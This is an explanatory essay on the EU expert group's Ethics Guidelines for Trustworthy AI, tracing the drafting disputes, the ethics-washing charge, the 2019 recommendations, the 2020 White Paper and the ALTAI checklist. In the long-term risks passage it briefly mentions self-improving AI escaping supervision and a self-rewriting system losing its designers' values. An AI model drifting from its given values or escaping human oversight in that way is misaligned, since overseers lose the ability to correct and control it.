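# The EU High-Level Expert Group's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI and their path into law

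## 2018 to April 2019: the expert group and what its guidelines say

The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* are a voluntary code for organisations that build or use artificial intelligence. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), made up of 52 experts from universities, companies and civil society, wrote them for the European Commission, the executive body that proposes European Union law. The group published them on 8 April 2019. They centre on seven requirements, from human oversight to accountability, that an AI system should meet to be called trustworthy. The Commission says these requirements guided its later steps towards legislation.

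### The mandate

The European Commission began looking for members of the expert group in March 2018. Their main task, according to the call for applications, was to draft guidelines by the end of the year, based on the EU's fundamental rights and covering questions such as fairness, safety, transparency and the future of work. The Commission published the strategy to which this work belonged, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018), on 25 April. It had three aims: to raise investment and spread the technology through the economy, to prepare workers and welfare systems for the change, and to ensure "an appropriate ethical and legal framework". Much of the strategy concerns money. By the Commission's figures, private investment in AI in 2016 was between €2.4 and €3.2 billion in Europe, against €12.1 to €18.6 billion in North America. The case for ethics was also partly commercial, since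 the Commission expected an approach based on European values to give the EU a competitive edge.

In June 2018 the Commission set up the AI HLEG to write ethics guidelines for the people who build and use AI, and policy and investment recommendations for EU institutions and national governments. The group could propose new binding rules in the recommendations. Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group at the Commission, describes its timetable in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The members had six months from their first meeting to produce a draft of the guidelines and three more to revise it, and many of them criticised this schedule. They met nine times in person before they adopted the text by consensus.

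The draft appeared on 18 December 2018. An open consultation drew more than 500 comments over the next six weeks, and member state representatives added their own on 22 January 2019. The group delivered its revised text in March and published it on 8 April. The recommendations followed on 26 June, and the Commission then extended the group's mandate by a year, to July 2020.

The division between the two tasks reflects the distinction between hard law, which authorities and courts enforce, and soft law, which is guidance that nobody can compel an organisation to follow. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is hard law. With some exceptions, it gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that a machine takes alone, and a data protection authority can take action against a bank that disregards that right. The guidelines are soft law, so a bank can ignore their advice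 to consult the people its credit model affects without breaking any rule.

Like other Commission expert groups, the AI HLEG had no power to make binding rules, as Smuha points out, and its mandate asked for voluntary guidance. The Commission had not presented such guidance as sufficient. Its April 2018 strategy described self-regulation as a source of first benchmarks and left public authorities responsible for keeping the law in line with fundamental rights.

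### Components, rights and principles

The experts define trustworthy AI by three components, all of which must hold throughout a system's life cycle. It must be lawful, complying with all applicable laws and regulations; ethical, adhering to ethical principles and values; and robust, both technically and socially, because a system can do harm even when its makers mean well. Some commenters had objected that trust is a relation between people and that nobody can properly trust a machine. In response, the group widened the term in the final text, applying trustworthiness to the whole arrangement of software, organisations and people around a system.

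The experts give guidance on only two of the three components they name, the ethical and the robust. They assume that organisations already obey the law, so a company will not find out from the guidelines whether it may lawfully run face recognition in a shop.

The ethical reasoning starts from the fundamental rights set out in the EU treaties and the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights: human dignity, individual freedom, democracy and the rule of law, equality and non-discrimination, and citizens' rights such as access to public documents. These rights are part of the lawful component as claims that a court can enforce, and they also support the ethical component as moral claims that every human being has. The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) uses informed consent to show how a right leads to a practice. Dignity means that every person has inherent worth, and people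 with such worth should be free to make choices about their own lives, which is the principle of autonomy. Informed consent matters because people need enough information to choose freely.

The final text derives four principles from fundamental rights. Respect for human autonomy forbids systems that unjustifiably coerce, deceive or manipulate people. Prevention of harm covers mental as well as physical integrity and calls for particular care where one side holds more power or information than the other, as between employers and employees. Fairness has a substantive side, the just distribution of benefits and burdens, and a procedural side, the ability to contest a decision and obtain redress. Explicability requires organisations to make processes transparent, be open about what a system can do and what it is for, and be able to explain its decisions as far as possible to the people affected.

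The seven requirements turn these principles into tasks for developers, who design and build systems, and for deployers, the companies and public bodies that use them in their work. End-users should be able to request that both groups uphold the requirements. The last chapter contains an assessment list, which breaks each requirement down into questions for a project team. The group issued the list in a pilot version and revised it in 2020.

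### What the seven requirements ask for

The Commission restated all seven requirements on the day of publication in its policy paper *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence*, COM(2019) 168. It added that how strictly to apply them should depend on context. For example, an application that suggests an unsuitable book needs less supervision than one that may misdiagnose a cancer.

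The first requirement is human agency and oversight. If a system could damage fundamental rights, the developer should assess that impact before building it. Users should receive enough knowledge to understand the system and, where they reasonably can, to challenge it. The experts distinguish three forms of oversight. Human-in-the-loop means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, though the experts consider this neither possible nor desirable in many cases. Human-on-the-loop means that people can intervene while designing the system and then monitor its operation. Human-in-command is the broadest form. People oversee the system's overall activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide when and how to use it. They can also decide not to use it at all, or to keep the power to override a particular result.

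In a welfare office that uses an AI system to handle claims, having a human in the loop means that an official can step into each decision. With a human on the loop, officials help to set the system up and then monitor how it performs. With a human in command, the office can also decide that claims involving children never go through the system. The experts say that a system needs more testing and stricter governance the less oversight people can exercise over it, but they do not assign an arrangement to each kind of use.

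Under the requirement of technical robustness and safety, developers should protect a system against attack, including attempts to corrupt its training data, and prepare a fallback in case something goes wrong. The system might switch from a statistical procedure to fixed rules, or stop and ask a human operator. Its results should be reproducible. Where errors are unavoidable, the system should at least indicate how likely they are.

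The privacy and data governance requirement covers both the data people provide and what the system infers about them, since records of behaviour can reveal a person's sexual orientation or political views. Developers should deal with biases and mistakes in a data set before training on it, and test and document the data at each step from planning to deployment. This also applies to systems that an organisation buys. Organisations should set rules for who may see personal data and when.

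Transparency largely means keeping records and informing people. Developers should document how they gathered and labelled the data, which algorithm they used and what the system decided. Deployers should be able to explain how much the system shapes their decisions and why they use it. People should know that they are dealing with a machine and what its limits are.

A neural network may give accurate results even though nobody can say which combination of inputs produced a particular one. The experts accept that such an explanation is not always possible. For these "black box" systems they allow three substitutes, provided the system as a whole respects fundamental rights: traceability (a record of the data and steps behind a result), auditability (the ability to examine the algorithm, the data and the design process), and plain communication about what the system can and cannot do. How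 much an organisation must do depends on the context and on how serious a wrong result would be. A loan applicant may therefore learn how the bank built and tested its model, but not why the bank rejected the application.

Under the fifth requirement (diversity, non-discrimination and fairness), developers should look for unfair bias early, both in the data and in the way they write the program. They should also hire people from varied backgrounds, design for users with disabilities, and consult those whom the system may affect, before and after launch. The sixth requirement (societal and environmental well-being) covers the energy and other resources a system consumes, its effects on people's social skills and relationships, and its use around elections and the forming of political opinion.

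Accountability means that somebody has to answer for an AI system's results. Internal and external auditors should be able to evaluate the system, and independent audits matter most where it affects fundamental rights or safety. Organisations should assess negative effects in proportion to the risk, protect people who report problems, and provide accessible redress. This requirement also includes the rule for handling conflicts between requirements.

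### When the requirements conflict

The guidelines' requirements can conflict. To check whether a recruitment system treats ethnic groups equally, a company may need personal data that the privacy requirement protects. A more explainable model may also be less accurate. In its December draft, the AI HLEG wrote that "there is no set way to deal with such trade-offs" and suggested going back to the EU treaties and the Charter and consulting an ethics expert. Commenters wanted more guidance, according to Smuha, and the group added a passage on trade-offs.

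The organisation should first identify the interests and values that the system affects. Where they conflict, it should acknowledge the trade-off openly, judge it by the risk to ethical principles, including fundamental rights, and give and document reasons for its choice. Whoever decides must be accountable for how the trade-off was made and keep reviewing it. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the development, deployment and use of the system "should not proceed in that form". This instruction was the main advance in April, since the draft already included the advice to document trade-offs. The experts exclude certain rights, such as human dignity, from any balancing.

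The guidelines use predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crimes will happen or who will commit them, as an example of a conflict between two principles. It may reduce crime, which serves the principle of prevention of harm, but it does so through surveillance that intrudes on the liberty and privacy protected by the principle of human autonomy. The experts do not say which principle should prevail in this case.

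If a police force follows the procedure in good faith, it estimates how many burglaries the software might prevent, describes the extra surveillance involved, records its reasons and makes a senior officer responsible. The guidelines do not specify how many burglaries justify how much surveillance. The experts say that a system's overall benefits should substantially exceed the foreseeable risks to individuals, but they offer no common measure for the two. Because privacy, unlike dignity, allows for some balancing, the instruction to stop applies only if the trade-off is found unacceptable, and the police force that wants the software makes that judgement. A neighbouring force could take the same steps with the same product and reject it, and both would have followed the guidelines. Since the instruction only rules out proceeding "in that form", a force could also drop the forecasts about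 named individuals, keep those about streets, and start again.

The experts acknowledge that practitioners cannot be expected to find the right solution from the principles alone, and they ask for reflection based on evidence rather than intuition. The rule therefore sets a procedure for deciding but does not determine the outcome. It is still useful because critics can challenge a written justification if the police disclose it, though the guidelines cannot compel disclosure.

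### From draft to final text

Smuha traces the three components to a complaint about the draft, which had only two, "ethical purpose" and technical robustness. The first combined respect for fundamental rights, compliance with regulation and adherence to ethical principles. Many commenters thought this confused law with ethics, and some suspected an attempt to substitute one for the other. A small legal task force within the group went through the text and separated "lawful" from "ethical". The group also dropped the slogan "made in Europe" as too narrow, since the framework should cover every AI system used in Europe, wherever its developer is based.

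The draft's five principles came from AI4People, a project that had added explicability to four principles from medical ethics (beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice). The final text changed non-maleficence to prevention of harm and justice to fairness, and dropped beneficence, the duty to "do good", from the list. Smuha counts beneficence among the most controversial points in the group and notes that opinions often did not divide between industry, academia and civil society.

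A song recommender that manipulates nobody passes a test of harm, but few companies could show that it does good, and an auditor would hardly know how to check. Yet a duty to do good would make an organisation explain why it is building a system, and the four remaining principles do much less to require that explanation. The sixth requirement keeps part of the idea. According to the summary on the European Commission's page for the guidelines, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), AI systems should benefit all human beings, including future generations.

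The AI HLEG reduced the requirements from ten to seven, combining most of the original ten in pairs. It had listed those ten alphabetically to stress that they were equally important.

| Draft, December 2018 | Final text, April 2019 |
|---|---|
| Governance of AI autonomy (human oversight); respect for human autonomy | Human agency and oversight |
| Robustness; safety | Technical robustness and safety |
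| Respect for privacy; data governance | Privacy and data governance |
| Transparency | Transparency |
| Design for all; non-discrimination | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |
| No separate requirement | Societal and environmental well-being |
| Accountability | Accountability |

The final list is shorter than the draft's but requires more. It includes the new sixth requirement and makes traceability, auditability and dialogue with stakeholders parts of requirements. In the draft, these three were methods, and the AI HLEG described its lists of methods as neither exhaustive nor mandatory. Accountability changed most. The draft covered it in one paragraph, mainly about compensation and apology after the event, whereas the April version begins before launch, with audits and impact assessments.

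### The Commission's response

In COM(2019) 168, the Commission welcomed the group's work as "valuable input for its policy-making" and supported the seven requirements. It also stated that the guidelines were non-binding and created no new legal obligations, although many existing EU rules, such as those on product safety and data protection, already reflected one or more of the requirements. However, the Commission's summary of the accountability requirement keeps the advice to handle trade-offs rationally and account for them, but omits the instruction not to proceed when no acceptable trade-off exists.

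According to Agence Europe's *Ethical dimension of artificial intelligence*, the Commission gave itself one year to see whether companies and other organisations would follow the seven requirements voluntarily or whether it would have to regulate.

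## 2018 to June 2019: the dispute over prohibitions and the charge of ethics washing

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, represented European universities in the expert group. Within a day of the guidelines' release, he attacked them in the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. In the article, *Ethics washing made in Europe*, he called them "a compromise of which I am not proud", but also the best text on the subject in the world. He believed that industry had taken the prohibitions out of the guidelines, and that companies were using the debate about ethics to delay binding law.

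### Who sat in the group

Of the group's 52 members, 23 came from companies, 19 from universities and research institutes, and 10 from civil society. *No red lines*, by the journalists Klöver and Fanta, also counts 23 from companies, but adds lobbying associations to reach 26 for industry, half the group. The lower figure may already include the associations. The December 2018 draft lists five business associations among the members, including DigitalEurope, which represents technology companies, and the European Banking Federation. Those five and the members listed under a company, an investment firm or a consultancy add up to 23. Industry therefore held between 44 and 50 percent of the seats, depending on the count. Klöver and Fanta count four experts in ethics.

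Ursula Pachl, who sat in the group for the European consumer organisation BEUC, told the two journalists that industry dominated it. She found it remarkable that no academic specialist in data protection was a member, given how much AI depends on data. The software company SAP, by contrast, was connected to the group through an employee, through its membership of DigitalEurope, and through the chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who sat on its supervisory board. The list in the draft gives other affiliations for Ala-Pietilä but not SAP.

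The group adopted the guidelines by consensus, so the number of seats mattered less than it would have in a vote. Smuha, the group's coordinator, argues that this kept any one camp from imposing its views. She adds that every member could have refused to sign and written a dissenting opinion, and that nobody did, so Metzinger must have signed too. But consensus also made it harder to prohibit uses of AI. The group's rules kept voting as a last resort, and as long as the group wanted to avoid a vote, a few determined members could block a prohibition.

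### The red lines

According to Metzinger, he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, were assigned to define "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI under any circumstances. After several workshops, they had a list that included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens as practised in China, automated identification of people by face recognition, and AI systems that conceal what they are. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that many industry members then pressed for the term "red lines" to be removed from the whole document.

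Pachl gave them a similar account and named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of DigitalEurope, as the person who made sure the term was removed. DigitalEurope's 65 member companies included Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

The accounts of the assignment, the workshops and the pressure from industry all come from participants. The two members named, Metzinger and Pachl, tell much the same story, which is better evidence than a single account. But both were unhappy with the outcome, so neither was a neutral observer. Bergmann's part in the work suggests that not everyone from industry opposed red lines from the start.

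Klöver and Fanta observe that the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" no longer appear in the final version. Neither term appears in the draft that the AI HLEG published on 18 December 2018 either, so if industry members had them removed, they did so in internal versions before then. The public consultation began only with the December draft, so outsiders had no red lines to defend.

All four of Metzinger's areas still appear in the draft under the heading "critical concerns", together with a fifth, the long-term risks of AI. Above the list, the experts admitted that they had not agreed on how far, if at all, these areas raised concerns, and they asked the public for advice. This confirms that there was a dispute, but it doesn't show who took which side.

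### The critical concerns in the two versions

In December the critical concerns appeared in the first chapter, next to the rights and principles they might violate. By April the group had moved them to the end of the document, after examples of beneficial AI. The five passages changed in different directions.

**Identification without consent.** The draft accepted that identifying people automatically can be desirable, for example to detect fraud or terrorist financing. The experts wanted a "default assumption" that "consent to identification has not been given" wherever neither existing law nor the protection of core values clearly justified identification. A shopping centre with face recognition cameras would have had to presume that its visitors had not agreed. The April text replaces this presumption with a requirement for a clear basis in existing law and, where that basis is consent,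 a practical way for people to give it meaningfully. The new wording closes one gap, because protecting "core values" is no longer an alternative to a legal basis. But it also leaves more to existing law, and the red lines had been proposed because that law might permit too much.

The passage on covert AI barely changed between the two versions. In both, people should always know whether they are dealing with a human or a machine, and developers and deployers are responsible for making sure they do. The experts also wanted a careful ethical assessment of robots built to look human, because people may become attached to or influenced by them.

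The kind of citizen scoring that most worried the experts was a large-scale, general assessment of a person's "moral personality" or "ethical integrity". Their December 2018 draft discussed such scoring only by public authorities. The final text of April 2019 added private actors, so a company that rated people's character across all areas of life would raise the same concern as a government. This addition is hard to explain as a concession to industry. The experts also asked for a clear justification for any scoring. But the final text omitted a much firmer sentence from the draft's chapter on fundamental rights, which said that citizens should "never be subject to systematic scoring by government". That sentence was the closest thing to a red line in the published draft. So a prohibition did disappear between December and April, although the public record does not show who removed it.

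**Lethal autonomous weapons** can select and attack individual targets without meaningful human control. The draft warned of an uncontrollable arms race but also claimed that such weapons can reduce collateral damage, "e.g. saving selectively children". The group dropped that claim from the final version. Both versions support a European Parliament resolution of September 2018 that called for a common, legally binding position on such weapons. This makes the passage the strongest of the five, though it is not a prohibition by the group itself. In *Geist aus der Flasche* (2021), an interview with the German magazine Forschung & Lehre, Metzinger recalled that many members had wanted restrictions on military AI, while others preferred to leave the matter to national governments.

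The draft named three possible developments that could pose long-term risks: artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents (systems that form their own moral judgements and act on them), and general AI that improves itself without supervision. Its footnotes explained, for example, that conscious machines might suffer in large numbers and that a system that keeps rewriting itself might lose the values its designers had given it. The experts considered these events improbable but potentially very harmful, and recommended spending money on reducing the uncertainty. The April text retains a short paragraph on long-term concerns and the need to reassess them regularly, but moves the examples to a footnote, which adds that many people consider them unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta write that the section "disappeared completely". That is an overstatement, but the final text doesn't explain why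 anyone was worried.

### What Metzinger meant by ethics washing

Ben Wagner had already written about "ethics-washing" in 2018, in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*. Metzinger defined it as keeping debates about ethics going "in order to delay, postpone, avoid" binding rules. He repeated this definition at a conference of university leaders in Paris, which Times Higher Education covered in *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019). The words "in order to" make this a charge about motive, which is difficult to prove. A company that sponsors an ethics institute because it is worried about its products may behave for years exactly like one that does so to keep legislators busy.

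Metzinger's main example at the conference was Facebook's donation of $7.5 million to the Technical University of Munich for an AI ethics centre. Christoph Lütge, the centre's head, replied that it had no obligation to Facebook and that the donation should be judged ethically by its outcome, whatever the donor's motives. That is a fair answer for a single centre but a less convincing defence of the whole field, because Metzinger was concerned about the time that passes without binding rules, for which no individual centre is responsible.

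He told Klöver and Fanta that politicians, as well as companies, sometimes used ethics as a substitute for regulation. He was blunter in the 2021 interview, saying that large companies wanted only voluntary commitments, staged pseudo-debates to gain time and openly threatened to leave Europe if it regulated them. But he thought they had one good argument, that strict standards might drive research and investment to countries with lower ones.

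Metzinger's op-ed, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, also objected to the phrase "trustworthy AI". He called it "conceptual nonsense", since only people can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He also warned that an unscrupulous government could do wrong more effectively with a robust, well-tested surveillance system than with a bad one. The group's definition of trustworthy AI also covered the people and organisations around a system, so that government's system would not qualify, however well it worked. But organisations applied the definition to themselves, with no outside assessment, so it gave no protection against the ones Metzinger had in mind.

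Metzinger's verdict on the text was less one-sided than the headline. *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Haggstrom, 2019) quotes him as calling the grounding in European fundamental values "excellent" and the choice of principles at least acceptable. Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician, had worked with Metzinger on passages that were left out of the final version. Metzinger thought the substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies had been destroyed.

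In the draft, the experts promised to work through four uses of AI: medical diagnosis and treatment, self-driving vehicles, insurance premiums, and profiling by the police. The final guidelines left these case studies out. Smuha says that the group planned to test the assessment list on such cases before releasing it but ran out of time. The omission mattered because detailed cases might have forced the group to say whether a particular police system was acceptable, but the lack of time is enough to explain it without a lobbying campaign.

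### The replies

The experts had anticipated part of the criticism. Both versions state that the guidelines are not meant to replace or discourage regulation, and the April version emphasizes this more. This statement is the group's agreed position and does not establish what individual members hoped to gain from the process.

Smuha also argues that critics who object to the guidelines' voluntary nature should complain to the Commission, which set the mandate, and not to the experts. Many EU laws already applied to AI, the Commission was reviewing several of them, and it had never declared a moratorium on new ones. She thinks the critics themselves treat ethics and law as substitutes for each other, which is the mistake they accuse others of making. This is a persuasive defence of the group's members, but it largely does not answer Metzinger's complaint about politicians, because the Commission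 itself had decided to ask for ethics first.

The one concrete piece of evidence for delay is Klöver and Fanta's report that the group suspended its discussions on legislation in November 2018 because it feared it would not finish the guidelines on time. Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl, who were responsible for drafting the recommendations, had already clashed in preliminary talks; DigitalEurope saw little need for stricter laws. The journalists point out that the interruption suited the companies, but they attribute it to the tight schedule and do not report that industry asked for it.

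The dispute over long-term risks fits poorly with the idea of a conflict between industry and ethicists. According to Smuha, general AI and artificial moral agents divided the group more than any other subject, and members were still arguing about them in the last hour of their last meeting. The public consultation was just as split. Klöver and Fanta report that the strongest resistance to including these concerns came from two academics, the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who threatened to leave the group if the concerns stayed in. If their account, which also comes from interviews with members, is right, the passage Metzinger cared about most was cut back largely because other scholars found it unrealistic. Smuha writes that opinions often did not follow the lines between interest groups, and she cites this dispute and the one over beneficence as examples,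 but not the one over red lines.

Industry welcomed the guidelines. On the day they were published, Bitkom (2019), the German digital association and a member of DigitalEurope, said that they should be the basis for every company developing or using AI in Europe. Companies could easily welcome a text that nobody can enforce, but Metzinger praised it in even stronger terms, so their approval is weak evidence that they had shaped the text to serve their own interests.

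### The recommendations of June 2019

On 26 June, eleven weeks after the guidelines, the High-Level Expert Group on AI published its advice to governments, *Policy and investment recommendations for trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The group had the same large industry contingent, but this time it called for a ban. ALLAI, an organisation that Dignum and another member, Catelijne Muller, had helped to found, summarised the advice in *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*. The summary's list begins with a ban on "AI enabled mass scale scoring of individuals". Such scoring might combine a person's criminal record with their behaviour on social media to judge their moral integrity.

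The experts were more cautious about banning surveillance than some of the coverage suggested. *EU should ban AI powered citizen scoring and mass surveillance say experts*, an article on the website of the digital rights organisation Access Now, reported that they wanted to prohibit mass surveillance as well. In ALLAI's summary, governments should "refrain from" disproportionate and mass surveillance, and Smart Cities Dive reports that the experts called for clear, strict rules on surveillance for national security. An intelligence agency could therefore continue to monitor people under such rules, but mass scoring would be unacceptable under any rules.

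The recommendations also reopened the question of binding law. Smuha reports that the experts asked the EU to explore regulation for the critical concerns, and to consider making traceability, auditability and oversight before use compulsory for AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives. A hospital that uses software to decide which patients to treat first could ignore the guidelines' advice on keeping records, but a law of this kind would require the records and a check of the system before use.

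If industry had wanted to keep the group from discussing legislation at all, it had failed by June. The ban on scoring was probably easier for companies to accept than the other red lines, since its best-known target was a government programme in China and few European firms depended on anything similar. The experts did not propose a comparable ban on face recognition, which companies were already selling. In *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions*, Access Now welcomed the ban on scoring and the call for stronger limits on biometrics (technology that identifies people by their bodies) and for criteria for red lines, but objected that the recommendations' overriding aim was to spread AI as quickly as possible.

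Fanny Hidvegi, Access Now's representative in the group, publicly criticised the recommendations, as did Metzinger. Boing Boing's *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring* (2019) said that much of the document was devoted to further study and called its proposed limits on emotion-tracking technology "maddeningly vague". The Commission was free to disregard all the recommendations. In April 2020 Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, two of the group's ethicists, complained in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission had failed to listen to its own experts.

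## 2019 to 2020: the self-assessment list and the Commission's White Paper

The assessment list at the end of the guidelines was a pilot version. The Commission invited organisations to test it from 26 June 2019, the day the expert group published its recommendations to governments. The experts released the finished list in July 2020. By then, the Commission had set out how it might turn several of the seven requirements into law.

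### The pilot

The trial ran until 1 December 2019. The European Commission collected feedback through a survey for everyone who registered, in-depth interviews with some organisations, and the European AI Alliance, an online forum where anyone could upload comments and examples of good practice. According to DataEthics.eu's *New Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, there were fifty interviews with selected companies, and separate questionnaires for technical and non-technical participants. More than 350 organisations took part. All of them had volunteered, so their answers are better evidence of how well the questions were worded than of whether a reluctant company would use the list.

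Participants wanted improvements to the list's feasibility, content, structure, and relationship to existing rules and best practice. According to the website for the finished list, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the High-Level Expert Group on AI shortened the list, removed overlapping questions, cut ambiguous adjectives, and let users skip questions that an earlier answer had made irrelevant. The group also separated legal obligations from recommendations, so that a company could tell which questions concerned duties it already had.

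In its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the European Commission also concluded from the pilot that existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight. An employer had to protect applicants' personal data, for example, but might have no specific duty to record how its software had ranked them. This is weak evidence against the view that the work on ethics served only to postpone legislation. The Commission used the trial of a voluntary list to show where binding rules were missing, but lawyers could have found the same gaps without a five-month trial.

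### The White Paper of February 2020

Ursula von der Leyen, who became President of the Commission in December 2019, had promised legislation on the human and ethical implications of AI in her political guidelines. As a first step, the Commission published a White Paper on 19 February 2020 with options for a law and invited public comments on them. The White Paper did not cover military uses of AI.

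The Commission found weaknesses in existing law besides those found in the pilot. General product safety law applied to products but not services, and it was unclear whether it covered software sold on its own. It also focused on safety when a product goes on the market, although a system that keeps learning can become dangerous later. Laws against discrimination applied to AI, but a person who suspected a biased decision might be unable to prove the bias if nobody could reconstruct how the system had reached the decision.

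The Commission proposed mandatory requirements for "high-risk" applications only. An application would normally qualify if it belonged to a sector where significant risks were likely, such as healthcare, transport, energy or parts of the public sector, and the particular use was also risky. Software that schedules hospital appointments would meet the first condition but usually not the second. Two exceptions would count as high-risk in every sector: AI used in recruitment or in ways that affect workers' rights, and remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places.

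For these applications, the European Commission listed six types of requirement, "taking into account the guidelines" of the expert group. These covered training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, human oversight, and special rules for remote biometric identification. The first five correspond to much of what the guidelines recommended.

| Requirement in the guidelines | Proposal for high-risk AI in the White Paper |
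|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human oversight, such as review of a decision before or after it takes effect, or a stop button |
| Technical robustness and safety | Accuracy, reproducible results, resistance to attack, and training data that cover dangerous situations |
| Privacy and data governance | Records of the training data and sometimes the data themselves; privacy left largely to existing law |
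| Transparency | Records of programming and training, information on a system's limits, and notice that people are dealing with AI |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Training data that adequately represent gender, ethnicity and similar characteristics |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None |
| Accountability | No separate requirement, but record-keeping, checks before sale and access to the courts cover part of it |

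In the White Paper, the Commission kept the parts of the guidelines that an inspector can check through documents or tests. It dropped the procedure for handling conflicts between requirements and the advice to consult people affected by a system. The White Paper mentions environmental impact as something to consider and as a possible theme for joint plans with member states, but imposes no duty. The Commission also promised a public debate about which circumstances, if any, might justify using face recognition in public places.

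The White Paper departed most from the guidelines on who should check AI systems. The guidelines let organisations assess themselves, but the Commission now thought that high-risk systems needed an objective assessment before they went on sale, which might include testing, certification and checks of the algorithms and training data. A developer whose system failed would have to correct it, for instance by retraining it on better data. Companies based outside the EU would face the same assessment if they sold in the EU, and systems that learn in use might need repeated assessments. For systems that were not high-risk, the Commission suggested a voluntary quality label, whose rules would bind any company that chose to use it.

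### Two ethicists respond

Metzinger and his fellow ethicist Mark Coeckelbergh called this pre-sale assessment the strongest proposal in the document. In their article for Tagesspiegel Background, they argued that ethics is best built in during development, and that such checks encourage companies to do so. They also welcomed the attention to climate change and to "mental safety risks", which they linked to Facebook's effect on its users. That connection is not in the text. The phrase comes from a summary of a separate report on safety and liability, and the Commission's only example was people working with humanoid robots.

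The rest of the article was much more critical. They complained that the Commission had written the White Paper without any direct input from the expert group and had published it without waiting for the group's final results. Members learned of it from the press. The article concluded that the few ethicists in the group had been "nothing but a fig leaf".

The White Paper supports the complaint about timing, since the Commission wrote in it that the group would finish revising its work by June 2020. The broader charge, that the Commission had mostly ignored the group's detailed proposals, is harder to reconcile with the text. The Commission listed all seven requirements, cited the group's definition of AI, relied on the pilot and proposed to make large parts of the guidelines compulsory. The charge fits the group's June 2019 recommendations better. The White Paper omits the ban on mass scoring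 of individuals and the 720 professorships in AI ethics that the experts had requested. The Commission proposed no new prohibitions, although it noted that a German government commission had recommended a complete ban on the most dangerous systems.

In *Und was ist mit der Ethik?*, the German version of their article, Metzinger and Coeckelbergh wrote that ethics was "almost" completely absent from the White Paper. The English version omits "almost". The German wording is more accurate, because record-keeping and human oversight had begun as ethical requirements and were now on their way to becoming legal ones. But the Commission did not discuss uses that might be wrong even with good records and a human supervisor. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh also asked whether the arms industry had intervened, because the White Paper ignored autonomous weapons. They offered no evidence of this, and the Commission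 had excluded military AI as a whole.

Their best argument concerned the test for high risk. They pointed out that applications move easily from one sector to another and that risks change over time, so anything not clearly marked as high-risk could enter Europe unchecked and do harm later. For example, a chatbot that gives teenagers dieting advice might escape the rules if its maker sold it as entertainment rather than healthcare. They were less convincing when they suggested that the Commission wanted to leave the private sector alone, because the exception for recruitment would cover every private employer. But the Commission itself seems to have found the boundaries hard to keep track of. It used the rejection of a credit card application to illustrate human oversight of high-risk AI, although finance was not among its example sectors.

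Others found the same fault. The Dublin think tank IIEA expected, in *An Intelligent Trust AI White Paper*, that the White Paper's high-risk test would leave many risks without new rules while overregulating other applications. According to CMS's *High-risk AI*, the US government's chief technology officer, Michael Kratsios, said the day after publication that the approach "clumsily attempts to bucket" technologies into two groups, and he preferred a spectrum. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh agreed with Kratsios on this even though they rejected the American approach to AI ethics, which suggests that the test was flawed and that the dispute was not just about how much to regulate.

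### The finished checklist

The expert group presented the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI) on 17 July 2020, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*. Organisations can leave out questions from the list's seven sections or add their own to suit their sector.

Organisations should carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they begin the self-assessment. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Fundamental Rights* offers sample questions based on the EU Charter and European human rights treaties. Could the system discriminate on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, disability or age? Does it respect children's rights and privacy? Could it limit someone's freedom to express an opinion, demonstrate peacefully or join a union? An employer might discover at this stage that its software marks down applicants who mention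 trade union work. The follow-up questions on discrimination cover whether the organisation has processes to test for it and correct it.

AI4Europe's *ALTAI assessment tool* describes a prototype web version built by the group's vice-chair and his team at University College Cork. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *How to complete ALTAI* recommends a mixed team that includes developers, lawyers, managers, purchasing staff and the employees who will work with the system. Some questions are only for describing the system. Answers to a second set, in blue, produce recommendations, and where the text is red, the organisation rates its own compliance. At the end, the tool displays the recommendations and a chart of how well the system meets each requirement.

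The chart depends on the organisation's own ratings, so a team that rates itself generously gets a flattering chart, and only the organisation sees the results. The experts say they do not guarantee that a system assessed this way meets the requirements. Inside Global Tech's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Self Assessment for Trustworthy AI* (2020) pointed out that ALTAI was not mandatory and that no scheme yet existed to certify that companies followed it.

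### Four questions for a recruitment tool

Suppose a company wants to use software that reads job applications and selects which ones a recruiter will see. Several questions in *Accountability*, an online copy of the last three sections of ALTAI, apply directly.

One question on the list is whether the company considered how well its data reflect the variety of people who will use the software or be judged by it. A "yes" shows only that someone thought about this. The team may have noticed that most of the people in its training data were men and used the data anyway. A related, more demanding question is whether the company has processes to test and monitor for bias throughout the system's life. The company can answer "yes" without reporting what the tests found.

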